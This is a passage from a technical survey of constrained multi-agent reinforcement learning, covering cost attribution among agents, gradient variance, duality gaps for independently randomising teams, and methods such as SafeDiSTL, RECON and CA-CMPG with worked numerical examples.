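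Each agent's influence on the cost matters for training, even when nobody needs to assign blame. An agent can weigh an action's reward against its cost only if it can tell how much cost the action caused. A broadcast cost gives every agent the team's total, which mixes the effect of the agent's own action with the effects of everyone else's.

Attribution can't fix every case where restraint is badly divided among agents. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) defines a team's inefficiency as the gap between its return and the best joint policy's return. An agent's marginal inefficiency is the most it could have raised the team's return by changing only its own policy. With a penalty of 10 per collision, the identical robots at the crossing get a Lagrangian of 0.2, while the best joint policy would get 1.1. The team's inefficiency is therefore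 0.9, but each robot's marginal inefficiency is zero because neither can improve the result alone.

### What a broadcast cost does to one agent's gradient

Suppose the team's cost is C = c₁ + … + c_N, where each agent's cost depends only on its own action and the costs are independent. Let ψ_i be the slope of the log-probability of agent i's sampled action with respect to its policy parameter. Policy-gradient methods multiply this slope, called the score, by the cost that followed:

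ψ_i C = ψ_i c_i + ψ_i × (the other agents' costs)

A score always averages to zero, because raising the probability of some actions lowers the probability of others by the same amount. The other agents' costs are independent of the score ψ_i, so the product of those costs and ψ_i also averages to zero and leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The variance is another matter. Assume that training subtracts each cost's average first, as a good critic roughly does, and that each cost has variance σ². Then

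Var(ψ_i C) = Var(ψ_i c_i) + (N − 1) × E[ψ_i²] × σ²

Every teammate adds the same amount of noise. To see how much, let each agent take a risky action half the time, at a cost of 1, and a safe action otherwise, at no cost. If the parameter is the log-odds of the risky action, the score is 0.5 after a risky action and −0.5 after a safe one. The centred costs are also 0.5 and −0.5, so agent i's own part of the product is always 0.25, which is the true gradient. All the noise comes from teammates:

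| Agents | True gradient | Standard deviation of one sample | Samples needed to cut the noise to a tenth of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 900 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 2.49 | 9,900 |

With ten agents, a single sample points in the right direction half the time, points in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and is exactly zero the remaining quarter of the time.

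Real costs are rarely this separate. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove a more general bound for teams with a common reward, which also covers r − λc at a fixed λ. They compare an estimate that uses the value of the whole joint action with one that averages over the teammates' actions. The joint estimate has extra variance of at most

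(N − 1) × (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected return, and B is the largest possible size of agent i's score. This is an upper limit, so the extra noise may be much smaller. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use the same linear form as an approximation and report that they verified it in a congestion game.

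Their formulas leave out shocks that hit many teammates at once. If all the other agents' costs rise and fall together, for reasons the critic can't predict, the added variance grows with (N − 1)² instead. The noise that cost adds to r − λc also grows in proportion to the multiplier λ.

### From noise to caution

Noise alone doesn't make agents cautious, because the errors it causes cancel over many batches. In a batch of ten meetings, one robot might go five times and wait five times, while teammates elsewhere crash during two of the ten. There is a 22% chance that both crashes coincide with the robot's going, which makes going look dangerous, and the same chance that both coincide with its waiting, which makes waiting look dangerous.

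Noise can cause over-avoidance only if these two errors have different effects. One possible reason they do is that inaction keeps the constraint cost low in every situation, whereas acting safely requires an agent to know which situations are dangerous.

Suppose an agent faces 100 situations equally often, and acting adds 0.2 to the expected cost in half of them. It collects 10,000 samples, acting in half, and each sample's cost has a standard deviation of 1. Across all situations, acting adds 0.1 on average, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.02, so the effect is clear. Within one situation, the agent has only 100 samples. The standard error is then 0.2, as large as the effect, and the agent can't tell dangerous situations from harmless ones. If the multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls, the quickest response is to act less everywhere. The agent then loses reward in the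 50 harmless situations without reducing the cost there.

Agents also get more evidence that they are acting too often than that they are acting too rarely. If an agent acts too often, it keeps being penalized, and the multiplier rises until the agent stops doing so. But an agent that has almost stopped acting rarely finds out that acting would have been fine. A falling multiplier removes the penalty but doesn't give the agent the experience it lacks.

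Zheng and colleagues describe a different way for a team to stall. Three robots push a package that is about to touch an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward, but all three receive the same penalty, so their corrections conflict and the package stops.

These accounts are plausible arguments, but the measurements so far concern noise in rewards, not costs. Kuba and colleagues, for example, derived the baseline that minimises the variance and found that it reduced fluctuations in the size of the gradient on all eight tasks where they measured them. They didn't test whether a noisier cost signal makes a constrained team more cautious. One could test this directly by adding noise to the broadcast cost without changing its average, then checking whether the team gives up more reward.

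### Counterfactual baselines and Shapley values

Credit assignment is the general problem of working out each agent's contribution to a shared result. Most methods are counterfactual, meaning they estimate what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

COMA (Foerster et al., 2018) holds the teammates' actions fixed and subtracts the average value of agent i's possible actions, weighted by its policy, from the value of the action it took. In the district with a cap of 10 kWh, suppose building 1 uses 3 or 5 kWh equally often. If the others use 7 in total, the excess is 0 or 2, with an average of 1. Using 5 counts as 1 above average and using 3 as 1 below. If the others use only 5, the total can't exceed the cap, so building 1 gets a signal of zero either way.

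Subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the baseline doesn't depend on agent i's own action and the score averages to zero. It changes only the gradient's variance, which can increase. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) points out that a plain shared reward amounts to a baseline of zero. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, with its minimum at some value b*, so a baseline gives lower variance than the shared reward only if it lies between 0 and 2b*.

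Researchers disagree about how well this works in large teams. Kuba and colleagues prove that COMA's extra variance has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of agents. Yang and Liu argue that the noise still grows, because such methods extract each agent's signal from the shared return. Both claims can be right, because the theorem assumes the critic's values are exact, while a real critic has to learn them from noisy returns. COMA also doesn't remove the noise from an agent's own exploration. In one example from Kuba and colleagues, an agent has three actions worth 2, 1 and 100 and usually picks the first. The variance is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the best baseline.

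An agent's Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the cost it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Suppose the three buildings use 5, 4 and 3 kWh, for an excess of 2. No two of them exceed the cap, so the last building to join adds the whole excess. Each building is last in a third of the orders, so its share is 2/3. The shares add up to the total, but computing them requires the cost for every possible subset of agents, and 20 agents have over a million subsets.

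Shares that add up to the team's cost can also weaken an agent's incentive to hold back, as in the example of the polluting farms. If building 1 uses another 0.1 kWh, the team's cost rises by 0.1 but building 1's share rises by only 0.033. A simpler measure, the team's cost minus its cost without building 1, rises by the full 0.1. This measure gives 2 for each building, and the sum of 6 doesn't match the team's cost, but that doesn't matter for training.

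*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) sets out when such signals are valid. The Shapley value preserves the correct gradient if it is computed by averaging over the actions that missing agents might have taken, instead of deleting the agents. Rewarding only the agent whose output the system used does not preserve it. Suppose two agents both answer a question correctly, and the system uses the first agent's answer 80% of the time. The first agent receives an average reward of 0.8, even though removing it would change nothing, and it can increase that reward by displacing its teammate. A rule that assigned the cost of a collision only to the car that struck the other would have a similar flaw, because a car could lower its cost by letting a teammate be the one that strikes.

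Ben-Gal and Tong also trained teams of small language models on school mathematics problems. Teams of nine agents learned faster with a contribution signal than with the shared reward, and could be trained at twice the learning rate. With three agents, no signal was clearly better than another. These results fit the idea that teammates' noise matters more in larger teams, though the experiment used rewards and had no cost limit.

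Constrained methods have often applied these ideas to the reward instead of the cost. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, measures how much each agent improves the team's coverage of a set of landmarks. Each agent already has its own constraint signal and multiplier.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a violation

SafeDiSTL, which Zheng and colleagues presented in October 2026, attributes the cost itself to individual agents. It starts from a safety rule, such as "the package never comes too close to an obstacle", written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time. The rule has a robustness margin, which is the smallest clearance at any point in the episode. The margin is positive if the team obeyed the rule throughout. If it is negative, its size shows how badly the team broke the rule.

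The method turns this margin into separate training signals as follows:

1. Measure the violation at every step and keep track of the worst one so far. Only an increase in this running maximum counts as new cost.
2. Differentiate the margin through a model of the dynamics to find how strongly each agent's action at each step affected it. A smooth approximation replaces the exact minimum, which would otherwise respond only to the single worst moment.
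3. Take the size of each agent's effect, ignoring its direction, and divide by the sum across agents. This gives weights that add up to 1 at every step.
4. Charge agent i the cost increment times its weight times N. The average charge then equals the original increment.
5. Train each agent on the team's reward advantage minus λ times its own cost advantage.
6. Update λ from the team's undivided cost, averaged over episodes.

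For example, suppose a package intrudes on the required clearance by these amounts:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Worst so far | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| New cost | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.01 |

The new costs add up to 0.06, the worst violation of the episode, whereas adding up the violation at every step would give 0.16. If the three robots' sensitivities at step 3 are 3, 1 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their charges are 0.054, 0.018 and 0.018, which average 0.03.

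Differentiating through the whole episode captures delayed effects, such as a push that brings the package to the obstacle several steps later. But it requires differentiable dynamics, which may be hard to obtain for robots that make a lot of physical contact. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the effects by changing actions slightly and rerunning the simulation. Their transport task has three agents, two force components per agent and 500 steps, so this could take 3,000 extra runs for one episode.

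The weights don't account for direction, so an agent can receive a high charge without having done anything wrong. A robot that pushes the package hard away from the obstacle can have the largest effect on the margin and so receive the largest charge. Its policy can still learn to push away, because doing so reduces the cost it is charged for.

A deeper problem is that the weights depend on the agents' own actions. An agent can lower the cost assigned to it by reducing the violation or by having less influence than its teammates, perhaps by barely touching the package. Attribution could therefore itself encourage agents to withdraw, although the shared reward works against this. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the total cost doesn't make the gradient unbiased. SafeDiSTL differs here from a counterfactual baseline, which changes only the gradient's noise.

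### Transport, navigation and traffic

Zheng and colleagues compared SafeDiSTL with MAPPO, which ignored the cost, and with the constrained baselines MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. The transport task is the package-pushing one, with one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, the four agents that must stay in contact pass through two barriers. The figures are averages over six training runs, in percentages of test episodes:

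| Task | Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 1 obstacle | MAPPO | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| | MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| | SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |
| Navigation | MAPPO | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| | MACPO | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
| | SafeDiSTL | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |

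SafeDiSTL's strongest result was with one obstacle, where it succeeded safely five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian. With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL succeeded safely in 16.2% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 4.5%. With three, the rates were 3.5% and 2.2%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In that setting, SafeDiSTL's teams also reached the goal less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian's and violated the limit slightly more often.

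These baselines failed to learn the transport task and its safety limit together, which is a different problem from being too cautious. MACPO's teams never delivered the package and still broke the clearance rule in 91% of episodes.

In navigation, SafeDiSTL's teams reached the goal more often than teams with no constraint. Zheng and colleagues suggest that staying close together reduced collisions with the obstacles. A constraint can evidently help a learner find a better policy, even though it can't raise the best achievable reward.

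The traffic task shows excessive caution most clearly. Six outer regions send vehicles to one another through a shared core, and an agent in each region controls how fast its traffic enters. The core may hold about 8,786 vehicles, and traffic leaves it at rates that vary randomly. Above a certain number of vehicles, adding more slows the traffic down. MACPO completed 47.6% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5% and SafeDiSTL 71.4%. All three nearly eliminated overloading. MAPPO-Lagrangian's teams spent 0.9% as much time above the limit as MAPPO's, and SafeDiSTL's spent 0.3%. Since SafeDiSTL completed far more trips than MAPPO-Lagrangian with no more overloading, at least 28.9 percentage points of MAPPO-Lagrangian's lost throughput were unnecessary.

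Something other than attribution may have recovered them. SafeDiSTL and MAPPO each trained one policy network for all the agents, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each agent. Sharing a network might have helped by itself, as it did in the StarCraft tests. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also used a per-step cost instead of the running maximum.

### What attribution itself contributed

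Zheng and colleagues also trained four versions that charged every agent equally and shared one network, as SafeDiSTL does. Two used the running maximum and two the per-step cost. Within each pair, one updated the multiplier with a fixed step size and the other with Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step sizes. Traffic figures are percentages of unconstrained MAPPO's, and the rest are percentages of episodes:

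| Version | Transport (1 obstacle): goal | Transport: no violation | Navigation: goal | Navigation: no violation | Traffic: trips | Traffic: time over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, running maximum | 0.5 | 74.4 | 54.3 | 2.6 | 78.6 | 0.5 |
| Equal, running maximum, Adam | 8.4 | 75.3 | 50.5 | 0.4 | 100.2 | 100.0 |
| Equal, per-step | 0.0 | 57.7 | 12.6 | 90.4 | 38.8 | 0.004 |
| Equal, per-step, Adam | 0.0 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 12.0 | 88.1 | 98.5 |
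| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 0.3 |

Transport provides good evidence for attribution. The best equal-charge version succeeded safely in 5.6% of one-obstacle episodes, compared with 35.6% for SafeDiSTL, a gap of about six times its standard error. Shared networks and the running maximum can't explain the gap, because that equal-charge version had both. The equal-charge teams mostly failed to deliver the package and still broke the clearance rule in a quarter to nearly half of the episodes.

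Lower noise seems unlikely to explain so large a gain, since each robot had only two teammates. Attribution also changes the average gradient, which may have helped in this task by directing corrections to whichever robot could move the package most. The advantage shrank as the task got harder. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL avoided violations in only 17.4% of episodes, compared with 70.8% for the equal-charge version with the running maximum and Adam. SafeDiSTL still had more safe successes, 3.5% compared with 0.6%.

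In navigation, charging the agents equally led to opposite failures. With the per-step cost and a fixed step size, the agents stayed connected in 90% of episodes, but they both stayed connected and reached the goal in only 12%. On average they ended more than 5 metres from the destination. With the running maximum, they reached the goal in 54% of episodes and stayed connected throughout in 2.6%, much like teams that had no limit. Equal charging therefore can't be what made the first team cautious.

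The two costs differ in scale. If a team is disconnected by 0.1 units for 100 steps, the per-step cost adds up to 10, while the running maximum is 0.1. The running maximum also doesn't increase after the worst moment, even if the team stays disconnected, so a team that has drifted apart has little reason to regroup. Either difference could explain the results. The method for updating the multiplier mattered just as much. Switching it to Adam with the per-step cost cut the share of violation-free episodes from 90% to 12%.

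Attribution made the navigating agents more careful, which is the opposite of curing excessive caution, but it still helped. With the running maximum, it raised the share of connected episodes from 2.6% to 54.7% and also improved the success rate.

In traffic, attribution appears to have been unnecessary. The equal-charge version with the running maximum and a fixed step size completed 78.6% as many trips as MAPPO, compared with 71.4% for SafeDiSTL, at a similarly low rate of overloading. The difference in trips is about 2.6 times its standard error. Vehicles from each region fill the core in much the same way, so there may have been little difference in influence to detect.

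The traffic results also suggest that the baselines' caution came more from how the cost was measured than from how it was divided among agents. With equal charges, a shared network and the per-step cost, throughput was 38.8%, close to that of MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Replacing the per-step cost with the running maximum doubled throughput, although results with the per-step cost varied widely between runs.

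### Large populations and side effects

SafeDiSTL's largest team had six agents, but the variance argument predicts the most trouble for teams of hundreds. In *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, Ling, Singh and colleagues (2023) study teams of that size in which interactions depend only on how many agents of each type are in each situation. In a crowded strait, for example, congestion depends on how many ships there are, not which ones. This should simplify attribution, because two ships of the same type that do the same thing in the same place have the same influence.

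Ling and colleagues report that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly in this setting. They attribute this to credit assignment, because the methods don't identify which agents contribute most to violations and need to change. In tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, their alternative, fictitious multi-agent reinforcement learning, reduced violations and needed much less data than earlier methods.

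Some joint costs become apparent only after the agents have learned their tasks. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes warehouse robots that each move shelves without trouble but together block a corridor that people need. The paper's method, RECON, first lets each robot plan its own task. A central monitor then calculates the penalty for the joint side effects and divides it among the robots.

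For each robot, RECON asks how far the penalty would fall if the robot had changed only the features that matter to the side effect and that it controls. In the corridor, that means imagining the robot with a smaller shelf in the same place. Let R be the current penalty, R* the largest possible penalty, and R_i the lowest that robot i could have achieved this way. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its score is

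b_i = ½ (R* + R − R_i)

and it receives the fraction b_i / (b₁ + … + b_N) of the penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend this to spare robots that are already doing their best, but the R* term limits how far it can. If R* is 10, the current penalty is 6, and only the first of two robots could have lowered it, to 2, the scores are 7 and 5. The robot that could do nothing still receives 42% of the penalty.

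This penalty can't make the robots sacrifice their tasks, because RECON gives the tasks strictly higher priority. A robot avoids side effects only by choosing among plans that serve its task equally well, or nearly so if the designer allows some slack. Some side effects therefore remain. RECON avoids excessive caution because the team has no cost limit to meet, but it gives up the guarantee that such a limit is meant to provide.

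The blame scores cover only the robots' original plans, and new plans can create new side effects. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a model to predict each robot's penalty in situations that haven't occurred yet. They tested this version on two wheeled robots making deliveries on a floor where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots were in states with side effects 40.3% of the time under their original plans and 10.3% with RECON. With difference rewards, which compare the penalty with what it would have been if one robot had behaved differently, the figure was 38.9%. A third method, in which each robot weighed its own task against the side effects, raised it to 46.8%.

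## When agents cannot coordinate their choices

Changing the penalties cannot make a team follow a policy that its agents are unable to carry out. Agents that randomise independently follow a product policy, which cannot guarantee that two agents make the same random choice at the same time. If the best use of a budget requires such matching choices, the team will fall short of it however well each agent learns.

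This problem arises mostly under a cost limit. A team with a common reward, no cost limit and a full view of the state always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so the agents lose no reward by choosing their actions independently. Under a limit on average cost, the best policy often takes a high-cost action only part of the time, and the agents then have to agree on when to take it.

### Lifting a load

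Two agents stand beside a heavy load, and each either lifts or rests. If both lift, the team gets a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. If only one lifts, the load doesn't move, so the reward is 0, but the cost is still 1. If both rest, the reward and the cost are 0. The budget is 0.5.

Suppose both agents can see the same coin toss. They lift together on heads and rest together on tails, for an average reward of 0.5 at an average cost of 0.5. No policy does better, because the reward is never higher than the cost.

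Without the coin, one agent lifts with probability p and the other with probability q. The expected reward is pq. The team avoids the cost only when both rest, so the expected cost is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). Within the budget, the expected reward is highest when the probabilities are equal and (1 − p)² = 0.5, which gives p = 0.293 and a reward of 0.293², or about 0.086. The agents use the whole budget, but in 41% of attempts one of them lifts alone, and the team incurs the cost without getting the reward.

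The loss depends on the budget:

| Budget | Reward with a shared coin | Each agent's chance of lifting without it | Reward without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.097 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.018 | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.293 | 0.086 | 0.414 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.180 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

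With a budget of 1, the limit doesn't bind, so the agents can always lift and the coin doesn't help. Independent agents lose nearly all of the available reward when the budget is small, but that reward is also small.

This loss counts as excessive conservatism only if the designer lets the agents share a coin. The most they can earn without one is 0.086, but if they can share a coin, the best reward is 0.5 and they are missing most of it.

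### Why no price on cost finds the best policy

A primal-dual method has a further problem, because it can't even find the policy that earns 0.086. With a budget of 0.5, the Lagrangian is

L = reward − λ(cost − 0.5)

Both lifting gives 1 − 0.5λ, both resting gives 0.5λ, and one lifting alone gives −0.5λ. A random policy gets an average of these values, so it never beats the best of them. The best response is for both to lift when λ is below 1 and for both to rest when λ is above 1. At λ = 1, both options give 0.5.

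The dual problem is to find the λ that makes the maximum of L smallest. Here the answer is λ = 1, with a dual value of 0.5. The duality gap is the dual value minus the best reward the constrained problem allows, so for independent agents it is 0.5 − 0.086, or about 0.414. At λ = 1, the best independent policy that satisfies the constraint has a Lagrangian of only 0.086, so an algorithm that maximizes L at this λ will not choose it.

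Training can therefore alternate between both agents lifting and both resting. While both lift, the cost is 0.5 over budget and λ rises. Once λ passes 1, both rest, the cost is 0.5 under budget, and λ falls. Over many updates, the reward and the cost both average about 0.5, but whichever policy the designer keeps either incurs twice the budgeted cost or earns no reward.

That description assumes the agents find the best *joint* response to each price. Agents that follow their own gradients do worse. If the other agent lifts with probability q, lifting more often changes the first agent's Lagrangian at the rate

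q − λ(1 − q)

When one agent lifts more often, the reward rises only if the other agent is also lifting, and the cost rises only if it isn't. Suppose exploration keeps each agent's probability of lifting between 0.01 and 0.99. If both agents are mostly resting, neither gains by lifting more until λ falls below about 0.01. If both are mostly lifting, neither gains by resting more until λ reaches 99, because the other agent's lifting already incurs the cost. With a step size of 0.05, λ takes about 4,000 updates to move from one threshold to the other, and then about as many to return. The team hardly does anything for half of this cycle, and its cost is double the budget for the other half.

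If the agents stop exploring while both are resting, they never start lifting again, because an agent earns nothing by lifting alone, even at λ = 0. A shared limit can therefore leave a team permanently too cautious, since the agents learn to rest when λ is high and keep resting after it falls to zero.

The best independent policy is also a stationary point, at λ = 0.414, where both agents' slopes are zero, but it is a saddle. If both agents lift slightly more than 0.293 of the time, each gains by lifting even more, and if both lift slightly less, each gains by resting. Sharing one network held the robots at their saddle in the two-robot crossing, but here it makes both agents change their policies in the same direction, which leads them away from the saddle.

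### Why a single agent has no gap

One controller in charge of both agents could toss the coin itself. More generally, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that a single agent's dual value equals the best reward it can earn within its limits. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).

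Their proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The expected reward and expected cost are both linear in this measure. The set of possible measures is convex, so if two policies have measures ρ₁ and ρ₂, some single policy has the measure halfway between them. By linearity, its expected reward and cost are also halfway between those of the two policies.

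For a central controller, the curve of best reward against budget never falls below a straight line joining two of its points, because halfway policies exist. A penalty of λ per unit of cost selects a point where a line of slope λ touches the curve from above, and the controller's curve has such a line at every budget. In the lifting example, this curve is the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The independent agents' curve has the same endpoints but falls below that line between them, as the table shows, so a penalty can select only the endpoints.

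The result nearly holds when a neural network represents the policy, provided the network can closely approximate any policy. Paternain and colleagues show that an error of at most ε in the action probabilities of every state changes the occupation measure by at most ε/(1 − γ). Separate networks for separate agents don't meet this condition because, however large they are, they can't closely approximate the joint policy that uses the shared coin.

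Even with one controller, a zero gap doesn't make training easy. At λ = 1, always lifting and always resting are both best responses, and λ alone doesn't determine how the controller should divide its time between them, which is equally.

### Why a team can have one

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that the single-agent result fails for product policies. The paper assumes that every agent sees the full state, so missing information does not cause the failure.

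A product policy can produce only occupation measures in which, in each state, the frequency of a joint action equals the product of the frequencies of the individual actions, suitably scaled. This condition is quadratic, and it makes the set of achievable measures non-convex. "Both always lift" and "both always rest" satisfy it, but the measure halfway between them doesn't. The shared coin produces that halfway measure, in which both agents lift together half the time, whereas independent agents who each lift half the time lift together only a quarter of the time.

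According to Chen and colleagues, no known polynomial-time algorithm solves problems that combine linear and quadratic equality constraints of this kind. The difficulty comes from combining cost limits with multiple agents. A single agent with cost limits needs only a linear program, and for a team with no limits, standard methods can compute a best policy from the full state.

Their argument for the gap has three steps:

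1. At any fixed λ, the team faces an ordinary cooperative problem with the reward r − λc. It has a best policy that isn't random, and every such policy is a product policy.
2. Independent agents and a central controller therefore have the same best Lagrangian at every λ, and so the same dual value.
3. The central controller is a single agent, so its dual value equals the best reward it can earn within the limits.

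The duality gap is therefore exactly the reward a team loses because its agents can't coordinate their random choices. A team can be far too cautious even when this gap is zero. At the two-robot crossing, for instance, independent robots can match a central controller, so there is no gap, yet identical robots waste most of their budget.

Chen and colleagues construct a game with a gap of 3/4 and prove that the gap can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) when rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also show that, when the gap is positive, a primal-dual method's reward after T iterations is at least that of the best product policy, minus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The amount by which the method exceeds the cost limits shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a floor that depends on the gap. The main risk identified by the theorem is therefore too much cost, but ordinary gradient training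 can also make agents too cautious, as with the lifting agents that get stuck at rest.

All these gaps come from small games designed to have a gap, so we can infer little from them about how large the gap is in a task like traffic control.

### Two proofs of the opposite

Before that, *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) had presented a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that the duality gap is zero for cooperative teams whose agents see different things. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) restated the theorem and built a primal-dual learning method on it.

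Neither common randomness nor memory explains the disagreement. Both papers state that the agents randomise independently. They let each agent remember its past observations and actions, while Chen and colleagues' policies depend only on the current state. But this difference can't matter in a task with a single decision, because the agents have no past to remember.

The lifting example, played once, meets all the conditions of the 2023 theorem. Each agent has two actions, the costs are bounded, and resting keeps the team strictly within its budget. The example fits the infinite horizon if every later step has no reward and no cost. The gap is still 0.414, so the theorem can't be right as stated.

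The problem seems to be in one step of the proof. Khan and Subramanian let each agent draw a whole policy at random before the start, from its own distribution. They then apply a minimax theorem, which lets them swap the order of optimising over policies and over λ if the Lagrangian has the right curvature. They argue that it does because an average is linear in the probability distribution it is taken over. An average is linear in the *joint* distribution over all the agents' policies, but an equal mixture of "both lift" and "both rest" makes the agents' choices dependent, so the team may not use it. If each agent's distribution is averaged separately instead, each agent lifts half the time, and at λ = 1 the Lagrangian drops from 0.5 to 0.

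The same researchers, Khan and Subramanian, describe the problem differently in a later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025). They write that when agents randomise independently, the set of occupation measures is generally not convex, so strong duality may fail. They restore convexity by letting the whole team draw its policies jointly. Whether the gap must be zero therefore depends on whether the agents share randomness, and the 2023 papers assumed that they don't.

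### Training without a multiplier

If multipliers can't find the best product policy, a method might do better without them. Chen and colleagues propose such a method, a primal algorithm that estimates the team's costs at every iteration. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, all the agents adjust their policies to reduce that violation. Otherwise they adjust their policies to raise the reward. Each agent needs only an estimate of how its own actions affect that cost or reward, averaged over what its teammates do.

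This works well for the lifting agents. Suppose both start by lifting a tenth of the time. While the cost is within the budget, only the reward matters, and lifting more always raises it a little, so both probabilities rise until the cost reaches 0.5. The agents then alternate between small steps for reward and small steps for cost, which keeps both probabilities near 0.293. If one agent lifts more often than the other, both kinds of step narrow the difference. This method therefore settles around the same policy that was an unstable saddle for the primal-dual method.

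Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for their game with a gap of 3/4, in which each agent should pick one of its actions a quarter of the time. With exact estimates, every policy the primal-dual method produces breaks a limit. The primal algorithm reaches the best policy from a range of starting points. After about 51,000 iterations at a step size of 0.001, both agents' probabilities of picking that action stay within 0.014 of a quarter. The algorithm's tolerance in this example is slightly negative, so it starts to correct the cost just before the team reaches the limit.

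They also construct a game where the outcome is reversed. The primal-dual method finds the best policy in one iteration, while the primal algorithm never satisfies the limit if the agents' two starting probabilities add up to 1. This condition includes the most common starting point, in which each agent picks each action half the time.

The primal algorithm has its own error term, the advantage gap. This is the largest difference between the benefit of a joint action and the sum of the benefits of each agent's part in it. When both lifting agents are resting, lifting together would raise the reward by 1, but neither agent would raise it by lifting alone. The advantage gap is therefore 1, the whole range of the reward, so the general guarantee is uninformative here, even though the algorithm finds the best policy. The gap is zero only when the agents' separate benefits add up to the joint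 benefit. Chen and colleagues recommend the primal algorithm when this is approximately true, but their own example shows that it can also work in other cases.

### Potential games and taking turns

The agents so far have shared one reward. Agents with separate rewards may still have a kind of common objective, called a potential. In a potential game, when only one agent changes its policy, the change in that agent's reward equals the change in the potential. The potential is the reward itself when the agents share one, and the sum of their rewards when each has its own and no agent affects another's. But a higher potential isn't always better for the group. In the prisoner's dilemma, which is a potential game, the potential is highest when both players defect.

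In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) study Markov potential games with limits on costs that depend on every agent's actions. They prove that the policy with the highest potential within the limits is a generalised Nash equilibrium. They also prove that penalising every agent by λ times the whole shared cost turns the game into a potential game with no limits. This simple method therefore applies to potential games as well as games with common rewards.

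But the duality gap remains. Their counterexample has a common reward, and each of two agents picks action 1 or 2:

| Joint action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick 1 | 3 | 0 |
| They differ | 2 | 0 |
| Both pick 2 | 4 | 1 |

With a budget of 0.5, the best independent agents each pick action 2 with probability 0.707, for a reward of 3.09. The dual value is 3.5, which is 0.41 higher and equals the reward the agents could get by coordinating with a shared coin. At the best multiplier, λ = 1, "both pick 1" and "both pick 2" are tied, although "both pick 1" is safe, with a reward of 3, and "both pick 2" has a cost of twice the budget. Alatur and colleagues conclude that solving the dual problem may give a team an unsafe policy.

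Their alternative, CA-CMPG, has agents take turns. It starts from a joint policy that meets the limits, and then repeats the following steps:

1. Each agent works out how much it could gain by changing its own policy within the limits, while the others keep theirs.
2. The agent with the largest gain makes its change.
3. If no agent could gain more than half the chosen tolerance ε, the process stops.

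When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent has a single-agent constrained problem, which has no duality gap. Because only one agent changes its policy at a time, two agents can't both claim the same unused cost budget.

The process has to end because every change raises the potential by more than ε/2. With a common reward between 0 and 1 per step over H steps, the total can't exceed H, so there are at most 2H/ε changes. For ten steps and a tolerance of 0.1, that is at most 200 changes.

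Agents that don't know the environment have to estimate their gains from samples. If they have a simulator that can start from any situation, the number of samples grows roughly as

H⁸ / (ε³ζ²)

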